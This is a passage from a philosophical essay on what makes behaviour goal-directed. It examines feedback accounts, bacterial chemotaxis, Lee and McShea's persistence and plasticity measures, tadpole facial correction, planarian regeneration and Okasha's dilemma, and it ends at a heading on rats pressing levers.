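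The car example shows that one description can cover the movements of a driver and a machine, but not that the two have the same purpose, or even that the movements reveal what the purpose is. Like the crouching of Scheffler's cat, the driver's behaviour may fit two goals equally well. She might be following the man to kill him, or to frighten him and brake at the last moment.

Taylor similarly argued in his rejoinder that we may have to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but a person does not have to watch her own behaviour to find out what she is trying to achieve. This suggests that a pattern of behaviour is evidence of a purpose and not the purpose itself, the distinction Okasha drew in reply to Nagel.

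Rosenblueth and Wiener had faulted Taylor for offering no account of his own. He admitted that this was fair, though he denied that it weakened his criticisms, and he supplied an account modelled on one that Ducasse had published in the 1920s in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. On this view, behaviour is purposeful when an agent wants some outcome, believes that the behaviour will help bring it about, and acts because of that desire and belief. Taylor understood both belief and desire broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

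On Taylor's account, the driver has a purpose and the torpedo presumably does not. But if beliefs need not involve conscious thought, a cybernetician can ask why the torpedo's wiring does not count as a belief that turning left will bring it closer to the noise. Taylor could reply that the man's belief is connected with many other things he might do, such as offering the chair to a guest or standing on it to change a light bulb, whereas the torpedo's wiring only moves a rudder. That is a real difference, but it could be one of degree, and it is unclear how many connections a belief needs.

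### The Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone

People can want things that do not exist, which is one advantage of explaining purpose by desire. Scheffler used this fact against feedback accounts in 1959, an objection that Lee and McShea report as the problem of the "missing goal-object". People have searched for the Holy Grail and for the philosopher's stone, a substance supposed to turn ordinary metals into gold, but neither could send a searcher any signal because neither existed.

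The search for the Grail is a more serious problem than the frog's strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time". The frog received a signal from the fly before it stopped receiving any it could use, but the seeker of the Grail never receives one.

A defender might point out that the seeker gets plenty of signals from other things, but those signals don't measure his distance from the goal itself. Suppose a knight hears that the Grail is in a certain castle. He rides toward it and corrects his route whenever he loses the road. These corrections bring him closer to the castle, which is only a means to his goal. When he arrives and finds no Grail, he learns only that he has not found it yet. That is an error of a sort, but it has no size or direction, so he can't use it to work out which way to move and how far, as the machine in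 the feedback loop could. He knows that he should keep looking, but not whether he is any closer than he was a year ago.

Redescribing the goal doesn't always supply the missing signal. Some alchemists who sought the stone may really have wanted gold, which exists, but another might have wanted the stone itself, as proof that his theory of metals was right. We could also say that the goal is always a condition, such as *having* the stone, rather than an object. That seems correct, and it fits the cases of blood and room temperature, where there is no object to reach. But a condition that never comes about cannot send a signal either.

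Some goals are impossible to achieve, and in 1984 the philosopher Douglas Ehring used such goals as an objection to Nagel. As Lee and McShea explain, Nagel required a system to be able to find a combination of its variables that achieves the goal, but no combination can achieve an impossible goal. For centuries people tried to construct, using only a ruler and compass, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this cannot be done, and some people kept trying. They still had a goal, so Nagel's requirement is too strong.

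A feedback account can handle impossible goals more easily than missing ones. Someone trying to square the circle can calculate how far the area of her square is from that of the circle. Some approximate constructions are wrong by less than one part in ten million, and a more complicated construction can always reduce the error further. Like the machine that halves its error at each step, she can get arbitrarily close to her goal and be sensitive to error throughout, even though she can never reach it. The knight's goal is not impossible in this sense, since there could have been a Grail, but he has no such measure of his progress.

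A salmon whose native stream has dried up shows how the source of a signal can differ from the goal. Salmon appear to use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the right stretch of coast, and then to follow the remembered smell of their home water upstream. A dry stream provides no smell, but the magnetic field is unchanged, so a salmon still at sea can correct its course toward a stream that no longer exists. The field does not indicate where the fish should go, since another salmon in the same place may be heading for a different river. The fish can detect an error from the field only by comparing it with something retained from early life.

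### Measuring error against a representation

The salmon example suggests a general reply to Scheffler. A system can compare its present state with an inner representation of the goal, in which case the goal itself need not exist. The knight can imagine holding the Grail and notice that he is not holding it.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, independently supports this view of control. Powers listed four blunders that had delayed the revolution cybernetics once seemed to promise in psychology, including the failure to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system. In the torpedo's case, an observer in an aircraft can see the distance between the torpedo and the ship, but the torpedo's circuits have only the signals from its microphones. If every system measures error by comparing things inside itself, then missing goals are not a special difficulty,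 because no system compares itself directly with its goal.

Even the 1943 paper contains a case that seems to need representation. The cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be, which is still an empty patch of floor that sends no signal of the mouse's arrival. The cat may represent the mouse's future position and steer toward it. But a pursuer that keeps a steadily moving target at a constant angle while the distance shrinks will also eventually meet it, without representing the meeting point. So a system that heads somewhere other than the source of its signal does not necessarily represent its destination.

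The reply seems right for the knight, but anyone who accepts it has to give up both the claim that purposeful behaviour requires signals *from the goal* and the method of studying purpose through inputs and outputs alone, because whether a system contains a representation depends on what is inside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had not followed that method strictly themselves. They called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact" and thought that a person who reaches for a glass of water selects a purpose, not a set of muscle movements. They argued that an experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain triggers the movement without the purpose.

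The reply also changes what error sensitivity can explain. Imagine two knights who ride the same roads and correct the same wrong turns, one looking for the Grail and the other for his lost brother. Their goals differ because one has the Grail in mind and the other his brother, and they would differ even if both knights went home before finding anything. Feedback can help to explain how each knight stays on the road, but the representation determines what he is looking for. A goal such as the Grail therefore gives us a reason to think that *some* goal-directed systems need representations, but no reason to think that a representation is enough, since someone can imagine the Grail and never look for it.

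If every goal-directed system measures error against a representation of its goal, the torpedo must represent its goal too. Tugby mentions Adams and Faber, philosophers who explored the idea that all goal-directed systems represent their goals, but he objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally do so. The torpedo's circuits compare one side with the other, and nothing in them obviously stands for a ship. We could count the balance point between the two sides as a representation, but then it is hard to deny that a thermostat's dial setting is one too. If we do not count it, either the torpedo has no goal or a system can have a goal without representing it.

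Someone could hold that there are two ways of having a goal. A simple system would be directed at whatever its signals lead it to, and a more complicated one at whatever it represents. Every goal-directed system would then need either signals from its goal or a representation of it, but neither would be necessary on its own. This view would fit both the torpedo and the knight. But it makes Okasha's worry about natural kinds more pressing, because we would need a further reason to think that the torpedo and the knight share a single property, rather than having two different properties that we call by the same name.

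## A bacterium climbing a chemical gradient: pursuit without a picture of the goal

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims toward food. Mayr had no doubt that such swimming is goal-directed, and Okasha reports that one of Mayr's examples of a goal was a bacterium reaching an area of higher oxygen. *E. coli* is a good test of whether a system must represent its goal to be goal-directed, because biologists understand how it swims almost as well as engineers understand a torpedo, and nobody designed the bacterium to reach a target.

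### Runs, tumbles and a short memory

An *E. coli* cell has six to eight long, rotating filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", staying in roughly the same place but turning to face a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about one second and an average tumble about a tenth of a second. Runs are not quite straight, because collisions with water molecules can turn a cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

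The cell compares the concentration of an attractive chemical now with the concentration a few seconds ago. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its front and back while it swims, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains. Each tumble points it in a largely random direction, so it cannot steer toward food. But it tumbles less when the concentration has risen, so runs in a good direction last longer than runs in a bad one. A blindfolded person could climb a hill the same way, by turning at random but walking further whenever the ground rose.

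The comparison depends on receptors that span the cell's inner membrane and control CheA, an enzyme that produces the signal for tumbling. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. By itself, this would make the cell respond to how much attractant there is, not to whether the amount is rising. The cell would hardly tumble in a rich patch and would swim straight through it.

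Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches small chemical groups called methyl groups to inactive receptors, making them more active. CheB removes methyl groups from active receptors, making them less active. If the attractant suddenly doubles, the receptors become less active, and CheR gradually adds methyl groups until the receptors are as active as before. In the meantime, the methyl groups still reflect the old concentration, and the cell tumbles less than usual. If the concentration keeps rising, methylation keeps lagging behind and the long runs continue.

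Receptor activity returns to the same baseline whether the surroundings are rich or poor. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that CheR works more slowly and CheB works faster as the receptors become more active, so the two rates are equal at only one level of activity. Because the rates depend on the receptors' activity and not on the concentration outside, that level is the same in all surroundings.

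### Does anything in the cell represent the food?

Nothing in this mechanism represents the food's location, since two cells on opposite sides of a lump of sugar can be in exactly the same internal state. Nothing represents having reached the food either. At the point of highest concentration, the cell keeps running and tumbling at its ordinary rate. It drifts away, and its longer runs back up the gradient tend to return it.

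The methyl groups are a better candidate for a representation. Biologists commonly describe them as a memory, as *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* does, and *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* describes fast adaptation as a way for cells to "forget" a stimulus. The methyl groups come close to meeting the definition because they carry information about the recent concentration and guide behaviour by carrying it. That information can also be wrong. If an experimenter attached extra methyl groups to the receptors, the cell would tumble as though it had just left a richer place.

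It seems reasonable to count the methyl groups as a very simple representation of the recent past. One objection is that methylation tracks the activity of the receptors and not the concentration itself, so perhaps it represents only something about the cell. But much of what an animal's brain registers about the world also reaches it through the activity of its sense organs. Another objection is that talk of memory adds nothing to the chemistry. *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* notes that one or two equations can often describe the signalling that controls the cell's swimming. But simple equations do not rule out a representation, because a model of this behaviour still needs some quantity that lags behind the concentration outside.

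The methyl groups reflect the conditions the cell has just left and don't specify the conditions it is heading for, so they don't support the view that every goal-directed system represents its *goal*.

A negative feedback loop restores the baseline, which makes it look more like a goal, but the loop regulates receptor activity, not the amount of food around the cell. If the baseline represented the cell's goal, the cell would achieve that goal whenever the concentration stopped changing, even in pure water. Yet a cell successfully climbing toward food stays away from its baseline throughout the climb.

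So *E. coli* contains a textbook feedback loop, but the loop's set point is not what the cell is pursuing, which makes it unclear whether the bacterium is sensitive to error at all. The torpedo's circuits measured how far it was off course, whereas the bacterium responds only to whether conditions are improving. It never measures how far it is from the food, or how far the present concentration falls short of a target. It is like a child looking for a hidden toy who is told only "warmer" or "colder". The child plainly has a goal, so either responding to improvement is enough for error sensitivity, or a system can have a goal without being sensitive to error in the strict sense.

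*E. coli* will also climb toward MeAsp, a chemical that experimenters often use to attract it but that it cannot feed on. If some state inside the cell meant "food this way", that state would be mistaken. But nothing in the mechanism makes this a mistake about food rather than a correct response to MeAsp. Natural selection presumably favoured the response because it usually led to food, so the function of climbing is to find food. As with the plankton that follow a lamp, that function does not determine what the behaviour is aimed at.

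### Measuring the pursuit

Perhaps the path of a bacterium can show what its chemistry does not. Lee and McShea calculated persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go toward the goal, and R is the proportion of moves that would go toward it by chance. A system scores about 0 if it moves at random and 1 if it always moves toward the goal. R depends on the surroundings. It is 1/2 on an open line, but 1/3 at the edge of a grid if only one of the three available moves leads toward the goal.

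Their formula for plasticity is

Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of the best-fitting line on a graph of path length against starting distance. If each extra metre of distance adds four metres to the path, Q is 0.25. Something that always goes straight to the goal scores 1.

Suppose an ant on a long wire takes steps of one centimetre, and 70 steps in every 100 go toward a crumb. Its persistence is

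P = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

In 100 steps it walks 100 centimetres and gets 40 centimetres closer. Each extra centimetre of starting distance therefore adds about 2.5 centimetres to its path, so Q is 1/2.5, which is also 0.4.

P and Q differ if the steps vary in length, because P counts moves regardless of length. Suppose that in every ten moves the ant makes five of one centimetre away from the crumb, four of one centimetre toward it and one of 20 centimetres toward it. Half its moves go each way, so P is 0. But it walks 29 centimetres and ends up 19 centimetres closer, so Q is about 0.66.

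Lee and McShea used recordings of *E. coli* swimming in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of MeAsp. They noted each cell's position every half second and analysed the channel in bands. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (about 52 percent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most of the other bands also had values of around 0.04. To measure plasticity, they picked an arbitrary line across the channel, treated it as the goal and examined the cells that reached it. The plasticity measure, Q, was 0.714 for one line and 0.502 for another at a higher MeAsp concentration.

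They also hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid and asked a person to find it with one finger, starting from the centre each time. Over 40 searches, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to about 12 grid units. There were few moves to count beyond that distance. Plasticity was 0.176. On average, the person began to feel the heat about four units (10 centimetres) away, and persistence was significantly higher within that range than outside it.

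So the person was more persistent but less plastic than the bacteria. Lee and McShea warn against making much of this because the two tasks were so different, and they note that a person immersed in MeAsp would have to worry about drowning rather than food.

### What the scores can establish

A marble in a bowl of honey scores higher than both the bacteria and the person. It creeps straight down the side and stops at the bottom without overshooting. Every move goes toward the bottom, so P is 1, and the path is as short as it can be, so Q is also 1.

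Lee and McShea could accept this, because they intend their measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. But they leave open the possibility that some threshold of persistence, or some combination of the two scores, might be necessary and sufficient. No minimum score could be both, because any minimum low enough to include the bacterium would also include the marble in honey.

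Requiring an intermediate level of persistence would not rule out the marble. If we took away the honey and shook the bowl, the marble would wander too, and enough shaking would bring its persistence down to 0.04. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argued that goal-directedness arises when something is partly free to wander and partly directed, but the shaken marble would also fit that description.

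Lee and McShea also conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because persistence and plasticity do. Their experiment with the hidden heat source gives a reason to doubt this. The person was trying to find the heat throughout each search, yet persistence was lower when the finger was too far away to feel it. Distance made the heat harder to find but didn't weaken the person's goal of finding it. The scores appear to measure how well a system pursues a goal under particular conditions. Having a goal may also come in degrees, but variation in performance is not evidence that it does.

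They also conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent components of goal-directedness, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. The evidence from the bacteria is weak. If cells that swim at a steady speed have a persistence of 0.04, they should travel about 25 times as far as the progress they make, and Q should also be about 0.04. The measured values are probably so much higher because they include only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them, which excluded most of the cells that wandered.

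This selection probably biases the slope, because the cells that start furthest away have the longest paths and are the most likely to be left out, which flattens the line and raises Q. Lee and McShea acknowledge the selection but see no reason why it should bias the slope.

The person's low plasticity is easier to explain, since the finger could wander a long way before it was close enough to feel anything. On a straight line, much of the independence comes from counting short and long moves equally. If we weight each move by its length, persistence becomes the distance gained divided by the distance travelled, which is Q.

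Lee and McShea's two experiments do not establish that persistence and plasticity are separate components of goal-directedness. They could still be right that goal-directedness has several components, and they suggest that another might be how consistent a system's persistence is over time.

### Implicit goals

If the bacterium has a goal, a system can have a goal without representing it. Someone who thinks representation is necessary has to say that the bacterium only seems to have a goal.

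In 2012, the philosopher Michael Trestman offered a way to avoid this choice by distinguishing explicit from implicit goal-directedness. Explicit goal-directedness involves representing a goal state, while implicit goal-directedness depends only on how behaviour is caused. Roughly, behaviour is implicitly directed at an outcome if the way its causes are organised makes it converge on that outcome from a range of circumstances. On this view, the bacterium has the implicit goal of reaching a higher concentration but no explicit goal.

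The two kinds of goal can conflict in a single agent. A tired driver whose explicit goal is to reach the dentist may keep turning toward her office, so that her driving converges on the office instead. Trestman also suspects that a system needs explicit representations to pursue something impossible under the laws of nature, such as a perpetual motion machine. The Alignment Forum's *Goal-Directedness* draws a similar distinction for artificial agents, some of which may steer their surroundings toward certain states without explicitly representing a goal internally.

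This makes the idea of two ways of having a goal more precise and explains why biologists and psychologists can both be right about the bacterium. But the marble's motion also converges on an outcome, so Trestman needs a restriction on how the causes are organised that excludes the marble without requiring a representation. One possible restriction is to require a mechanism like the bacterium's, which registers changes in the surroundings and alters the bacterium's behaviour in response.

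### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that a goal-directed system is guided by something outside it, a larger physical structure they call a field. The system always moves or changes within this field, which can redirect it because the field is present wherever the system wanders. The torpedo's field is the sound spreading from the ship, and the bacterium's is the chemical gradient.

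One example is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles don't steal it. Researchers found that beetles navigate by the Milky Way. When they fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented.

On this account, goals do not involve backwards causation. McShea says on the web page *Teleology* that something large in space directs the system, not something in the future. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) present this as a correction to Aristotle, who thought that human intentions guide artefacts from outside but that an inner nature guides living things.

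If this view is right, representation is not necessary for having a goal. The bacterium can find food without a picture of where it is because it can follow the gradient at every point.

But Babcock and McShea also write that "it is always and only the field that directs", which seems too strong. Nothing in a gradient makes uphill the goal. *E. coli* swims up a gradient of an attractant and down a gradient of a repellent because its receptors affect tumbling in opposite ways. If its receptors responded to an attractant as they do to a repellent, the cell would swim down the same gradient.

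Babcock and McShea's hardest example has the same problem. In the Arctic summer, mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds move to where there are fewer mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea count the whole mosquito population as a field that directs the herd. But birds that eat mosquitoes could follow the same field in the opposite direction. The field helps explain how each animal finds its way, but the animal's own makeup determines which way it tries to go.

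This does not show that the bacterium represents its goal. The cell tumbles less as the concentration rises, which is enough to move it up the gradient. That response does not represent anything, including the place the cell will reach.

Human desires are harder to fit into the account. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) suggest that a desire is itself a field in the brain that surrounds and directs the mechanisms of thought and movement. They admit that this idea is speculative and lacks positive evidence. Even if such fields exist, they would have to explain what makes one knight's field a desire for the Grail and another's a desire to find his brother. The obvious answer is that the two fields represent different things.

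McShea and Babcock also accept that a ball rolling in a bowl is goal-directed, with gravity as its field, though only to a very small degree. They now measure the degree by how many levels of direction a system contains. Gravity directs the ball, but nothing inside the ball directs anything else. A bacterium has some internal direction, and a beetle has a great deal. This ranks them as most people would expect, whereas P and Q can rank the ball first. But it is not clear that extra levels make a system *more* directed at a goal. A beetle pursues more goals than a bacterium, in more complicated ways, but when both are looking for food, it is hard to say in what sense the beetle is more directed at it.

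Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the field account treats too many physical processes as goal-directed. He distinguishes processes that merely run down toward equilibrium from systems that use such processes to stay away from it, as living things do. This distinction would separate the bacterium from the marble without attributing any representation to the bacterium.

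Someone who still thinks the bacterium must represent its goal could look for that representation in the genes that specify its receptors, rather than in the receptors themselves. This is roughly where Mayr thought the goals of living things were encoded.

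## A tadpole becoming a frog: whether a biological program represents a goal

A tadpole reliably grows legs, loses its tail and becomes a frog, and its development corrects for some disturbances. Mayr counted development as goal-directed, yet few people think that an embryo wants to be a frog. If the embryo has a goal, then either a system can have a goal without representing it, or something without a mind can represent a goal.

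### Mayr's program

According to Okasha, Mayr thought that a goal-directed process has an endpoint, stops when it reaches it, and is guided by an evolved program. By a program he mainly meant instructions written in DNA. The program exists before the process starts, so the future frog doesn't have to cause the tadpole's development. A "closed" program contains only inherited instructions, while an "open" one can also take in what an animal learns. Mayr thought that negative feedback makes these processes more precise but is not what makes them goal-directed.

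The first feature does not fit all of his examples, because a bacterium keeps swimming after it reaches the richest spot, and a body never finishes regulating its temperature.

On the second feature, Mayr held that a program encodes the goal of a process because it encodes the instructions for that process. But instructions can lead to a goal without specifying it. "Turn left, walk 200 metres, turn right" may take a visitor to the station without mentioning the station. If the road is closed, a visitor with only these directions can't look for another way there, as a visitor with the address could. DNA could likewise contain instructions for building a frog without containing anything that specifies a frog.

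Nagel's counterexample was the knee reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle contracts and the leg kicks. Inherited wiring controls the kick, but the kick doesn't seem to be aimed at anything. Mayr could answer that the tap triggers the reflex artificially, by briefly stretching the muscle, and that the reflex normally helps people stay upright by resisting unexpected stretches. That may show that the reflex as a whole has a goal. But this answer relies on the reflex correcting something, not on its being programmed, so it doesn't support the claim that a program is enough.

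Nagel also found the idea of an open program obscure. Okasha argues that Nagel confused what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. This answers Nagel's complaint that nobody inspects the program. It does not answer his example of the knee reflex, which is meant to show that a process can be programmed without being goal-directed, regardless of how we find out.

Okasha raises a different objection to Mayr, that the genome doesn't behave much like a program. Which genes are active often depends on conditions outside them. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Genes are necessary for development, but it is hard to see why they should count as the program and temperature only as a condition for running it.

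### Woodfield's analogy with wanting

Woodfield thought that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, and that we extend it to any process produced by an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that this extension fails for the tadpole. Even if some part of its genetic material represents the adult frog, he argued, that material does not resemble a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha thinks Nagel's objection is strong, since the growth of a body is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal.

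Whether the analogy fails depends on which features of wanting matter. A thirsty person's desire for water specifies an outcome, lasts until she drinks, and leads her to the tap or the fridge, whichever is nearer. It also combines with her beliefs about where water is, and it may feel like something. Nothing in a tadpole's development plausibly combines with beliefs or feels like something, but something in it might specify an outcome, last until that outcome is reached, and lead to different steps in different circumstances.

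Woodfield could say that the first three are enough. But then wanting plays no role in his account, which requires only an inner state that specifies an outcome and guides the process toward it. Such a state need not be mental. We would have to study tadpoles to find out whether they have one, and we could start by disturbing their development to see whether they have anything more than directions.

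### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

In 2012, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin interfered with a pump that moves protons across cell membranes in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. This altered the cells' voltage, acidity and gene activity and produced tadpoles with a wide range of facial defects, according to *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, 2019). Vandenberg and her colleagues then tracked the facial structures as the tadpoles grew, and found that misshapen and misplaced jaws and gill arches became much more normal over the first few months.

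The displaced parts moved differently from the same parts in normal tadpoles. If each part had followed fixed directions, a jaw that started too far left would have ended up too far left. The measured correction came before metamorphosis, although the experiment is best known for producing largely normal frogs from badly deformed tadpoles. The tadpoles were acquiring normal tadpole faces, and some defects remained.

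Pinet and colleagues repeated the test with four other treatments. They scored the tadpoles' facial cartilage when feeding began and again just before the hind legs grew.

- After thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, more than 60 percent of the tadpoles had severely malformed cartilage at first, but only 13 percent did later.
- After ethanol, the severe cases fell from 24 to 12 percent.
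- After an injection that hinders the formation of cartilage, the share with any noticeable malformation fell from about 80 to 43 percent.
- After a drug called ICI 118,551, between 90 and 98 percent had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage.

Figures like these could improve simply because the worst-affected tadpoles died. But Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles, and most of those with misshapen eyes after thioridazine eventually matched untreated tadpoles. The results from the last group suggest that tadpoles can reshape facial cartilage but cannot build it when it is missing.

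Correction can fail even when the parts are present. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, a drug used against parasites. The thioridazine tadpoles largely recovered, but the defects caused by ivermectin persisted or got worse. One cartilage of the lower jaw deteriorated in every ivermectin tadpole. Each measurement came from a single batch of animals, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the difference between the drugs is large.

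These failures do not show that the tadpoles lack a target, because a system can have a target and be unable to reach it. Ivermectin might prevent the tissue from detecting the error, or only from acting on it.

Partial recoveries are more informative. Pinet and colleagues found that one of a tadpole's two malformed eyes could improve drastically while the other did not, and Jones and colleagues found that some jaw muscles recovered although the cartilage next to them stayed abnormal. So the parts of a face can recover separately. Vandenberg and her colleagues suggested that each structure measures its position relative to its neighbours and adjusts it. People in a crowded lift similarly spread out evenly without needing a plan of the lift, because each moves away from whoever is closest.

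If that is right, the tadpole is sensitive only to local errors. Something in the tissue may specify how far a nostril should be from an eye without anything specifying a whole face. The local distances together determine the face, but they need not represent it. Similarly, the lengths of a triangle's sides determine its area, but a list of those lengths need not represent the area. The list would represent the area if something used it to find the area. Nothing found so far in tadpoles uses the local distances to work out what a face should look like.

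### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Oviedo and colleagues cut pieces from planarians and briefly put them in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical and chemical signals. Back in plain water, many pieces grew a second head where the tail should have been. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a 2016 review of such work, describes two-headed worms that grew two heads again when researchers recut them in plain water, long after the octanol had left their tissues.

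In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin interprets such results as a change of goal. He argues that a planarian has a *target morphology*, the anatomy at which regeneration stops, which works like a thermostat's set point. On this view, the octanol rewrote the stored target without altering the genes, and the same cells then built a different body.

Levin's view has attracted recent support. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) interprets work on bioelectricity as showing that tissues store, recall and correct target patterns without relying on a nervous system. *Aging as a Loss of Goal‐Directedness* (2025) describes simulated bodies that lost their eyes with age, while a statistical measure of stored information remained high where the eyes had been. But such measures can be high merely because a system's past helps to predict its present. This is true of a pendulum,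 whose past positions predict its next position very well even though nothing in it represents anything.

The rival reading is that planarians have two stable states and the octanol moved them from one to the other. A marble in a tray with two hollows shows how a disturbance can have a lasting effect without rewriting a goal. A hard push sends the marble from the left hollow into the right one, and from then on it returns to the right hollow after a nudge.

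Several findings fit this reading. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel* (2017) notes that blocking a single protein, β-catenin, also produces two heads. Other researchers have suggested that this protein works as a switch. Two-headed worms also occasionally appear without treatment, as though the marble had crossed over by itself. One biologist found four in a single culture.

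Research from Levin's laboratory suggests how the two-headed state could maintain itself. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) modelled regeneration on a computer. In their model, nerves carry chemicals in particular directions along the body, and the resulting concentrations determine where a head or tail grows. The model correctly predicted the results of new kinds of cut. In a two-headed worm, the nerves run in two opposite directions, so a piece that keeps this arrangement could grow two heads and pass the arrangement on without containing a picture of a two-headed worm. Pietak and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they use the term "target morphology" themselves.

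Levin could reply that the arrangement of the nerves *is* the stored target. It exists before the heads do, it differs from the headless piece's present anatomy, and it guides growth until the anatomy matches it. But the shape of a bowl also exists before a marble reaches the bottom, and it determines where the marble stops. If fixing the endpoint were enough to represent it, the bowl would represent its own lowest point. A system with a set point also compares its present state with that set point. To show that planarians have one, researchers would need to find this comparison as well as the lasting change.

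Levin's best evidence may come from worms that look normal. Durant and colleagues found in 2017 that some worms treated with octanol regrew a single head, but when researchers cut them again in plain water, some of the pieces grew two. Whatever had changed was hidden until the second injury. This resembles a stored plan that differs from the worm's current body. But the outcome was random, and a plan that left the number of heads open would be odd. The result is easier to explain if the treatment left the worms near the boundary between two stable states, where a small difference decides whether a piece grows one head or two.

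Octanol can also change the shape of a head without making the change permanent. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) reports that decapitated worms of one species, after brief treatment with octanol, grew heads resembling those of other species. The heads returned to their usual shape within weeks, so even if octanol can rewrite targets, it evidently did not rewrite the target for head shape here. A computer model of interacting cells reproduced the other species' head shapes, which suggests that these too are states the process can easily reach.

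A deer's antlers are harder to explain with a switch. Levin describes how a wound to an antler one year can produce an extra branch in the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the wounded antler. The wound can be almost anywhere on the antler, so some tissue must retain more information about its location than a switch with a few positions could hold. As with the bacterium's methyl groups, this is good evidence for a record of the past but weaker evidence for a representation of a goal. The extra branch might be more like a scar that keeps coming back than something the deer's body is trying to build.

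Two papers from October 2026 are more cautious than Levin. Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, argues that treating the electrical activity of cells as information is a provisional mapping, which researchers adopt partly by stipulation and partly because experiments support it. It can guide good research before anyone has shown it to be correct. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* (2026) points out that a temporary change in voltage can alter later development. Even if planarians store a target, they may not store it electrically.

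The planarian experiments are strong evidence against Mayr's version of the program, since worms with the same genes can reliably form different bodies. They do not yet show that a representation determines the body's form instead. They also do not rule this out, because a system with a stored target could also have two stable states.

### Okasha's dilemma

Okasha argues that either goal-directed processes share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the end state that helps bring that state about, or they are not a natural kind and we project goals onto nature.

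He denies that human action and the regulation of body temperature share a pattern of behaviour. This is partly because of the problems of the marble and of missing goals, and partly because people give up so often that their behaviour does not look much like temperature regulation. If both belong to one kind, their similarity must be internal.

He prefers representations to Mayr's programs partly because cognitive science already needs them, and partly because they explain why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed, since it involves conscious representations. But for this account to cover embryos, some state of the genome would probably have to represent the adult, and whether any does is controversial. A gene specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, and it is natural to call this a code, but no gene specifies the shape of a frog in the same way.

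The alternative is projection, the view that these processes share only the reaction they provoke in us. Psychologists have found that people see purposes everywhere from an early age, which lends this view some support. Unlike Woodfield, who thought that the processes themselves involve states like wanting, a projectivist needs only a similarity in how we react to them. Some projectivists would remove talk of goals from biology, and others would keep it as a useful fiction.

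Evidence that people tend to see too many goals is a reason to distrust some of our judgements about goals, but it doesn't show which ones. People also see faces in clouds, and they are still right that other people have faces.

The variety of goal-directed processes doesn't show that we project goals onto them either. Vehicles are not a natural kind, and understanding how a bicycle works tells us little about a hovercraft, but whether something can carry a person across town doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to it. By contrast, a plant is a weed only if someone doesn't want it there. Okasha gives good reasons to doubt that goal-directed processes are a natural kind, as gold is, but whether a process is goal-directed could still be independent of our reactions, just as whether something is a vehicle is.

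Okasha's dilemma leaves out the possibility that goal-directed processes share an internal mechanism that registers departures from some condition and acts to reduce them, whether or not anything represents the finished result. The tadpole's face may well have such a mechanism. This proposal has trouble with the knight and the Grail, and it fits the bacterium only if responding to improvement counts as registering an error. So it may not describe a single kind, but it is still an alternative to both of Okasha's options.

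Projection also makes it hard to decide whose reactions count. Someone watching a speeded-up film of a tadpole's jaw sliding into place may feel sure that it is heading somewhere, but a biologist who learns that each part is only adjusting its distance from its neighbours may lose that feeling. Most people would say that she has learned something relevant to whether the jaw has a goal. If goals were only what provokes the reaction, it would be unclear why hers should matter more.

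Suppose representation turns out to be the feature that unites rats, people and perhaps some machines, and that embryos lack it. Okasha says that if the shared feature picks out the "wrong" class of processes, we should conclude that the traditional class is not a natural kind. He is right about the traditional class, but it would not follow that goals are a projection. People used to call whales fish. When biologists found that whales are mammals, they stopped classifying them as fish, but nobody concluded that fish exist only in the observer's mind. We might similarly stop classifying embryos as things with goals.

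## A rat pressing a lever: acting on what the outcome is worth

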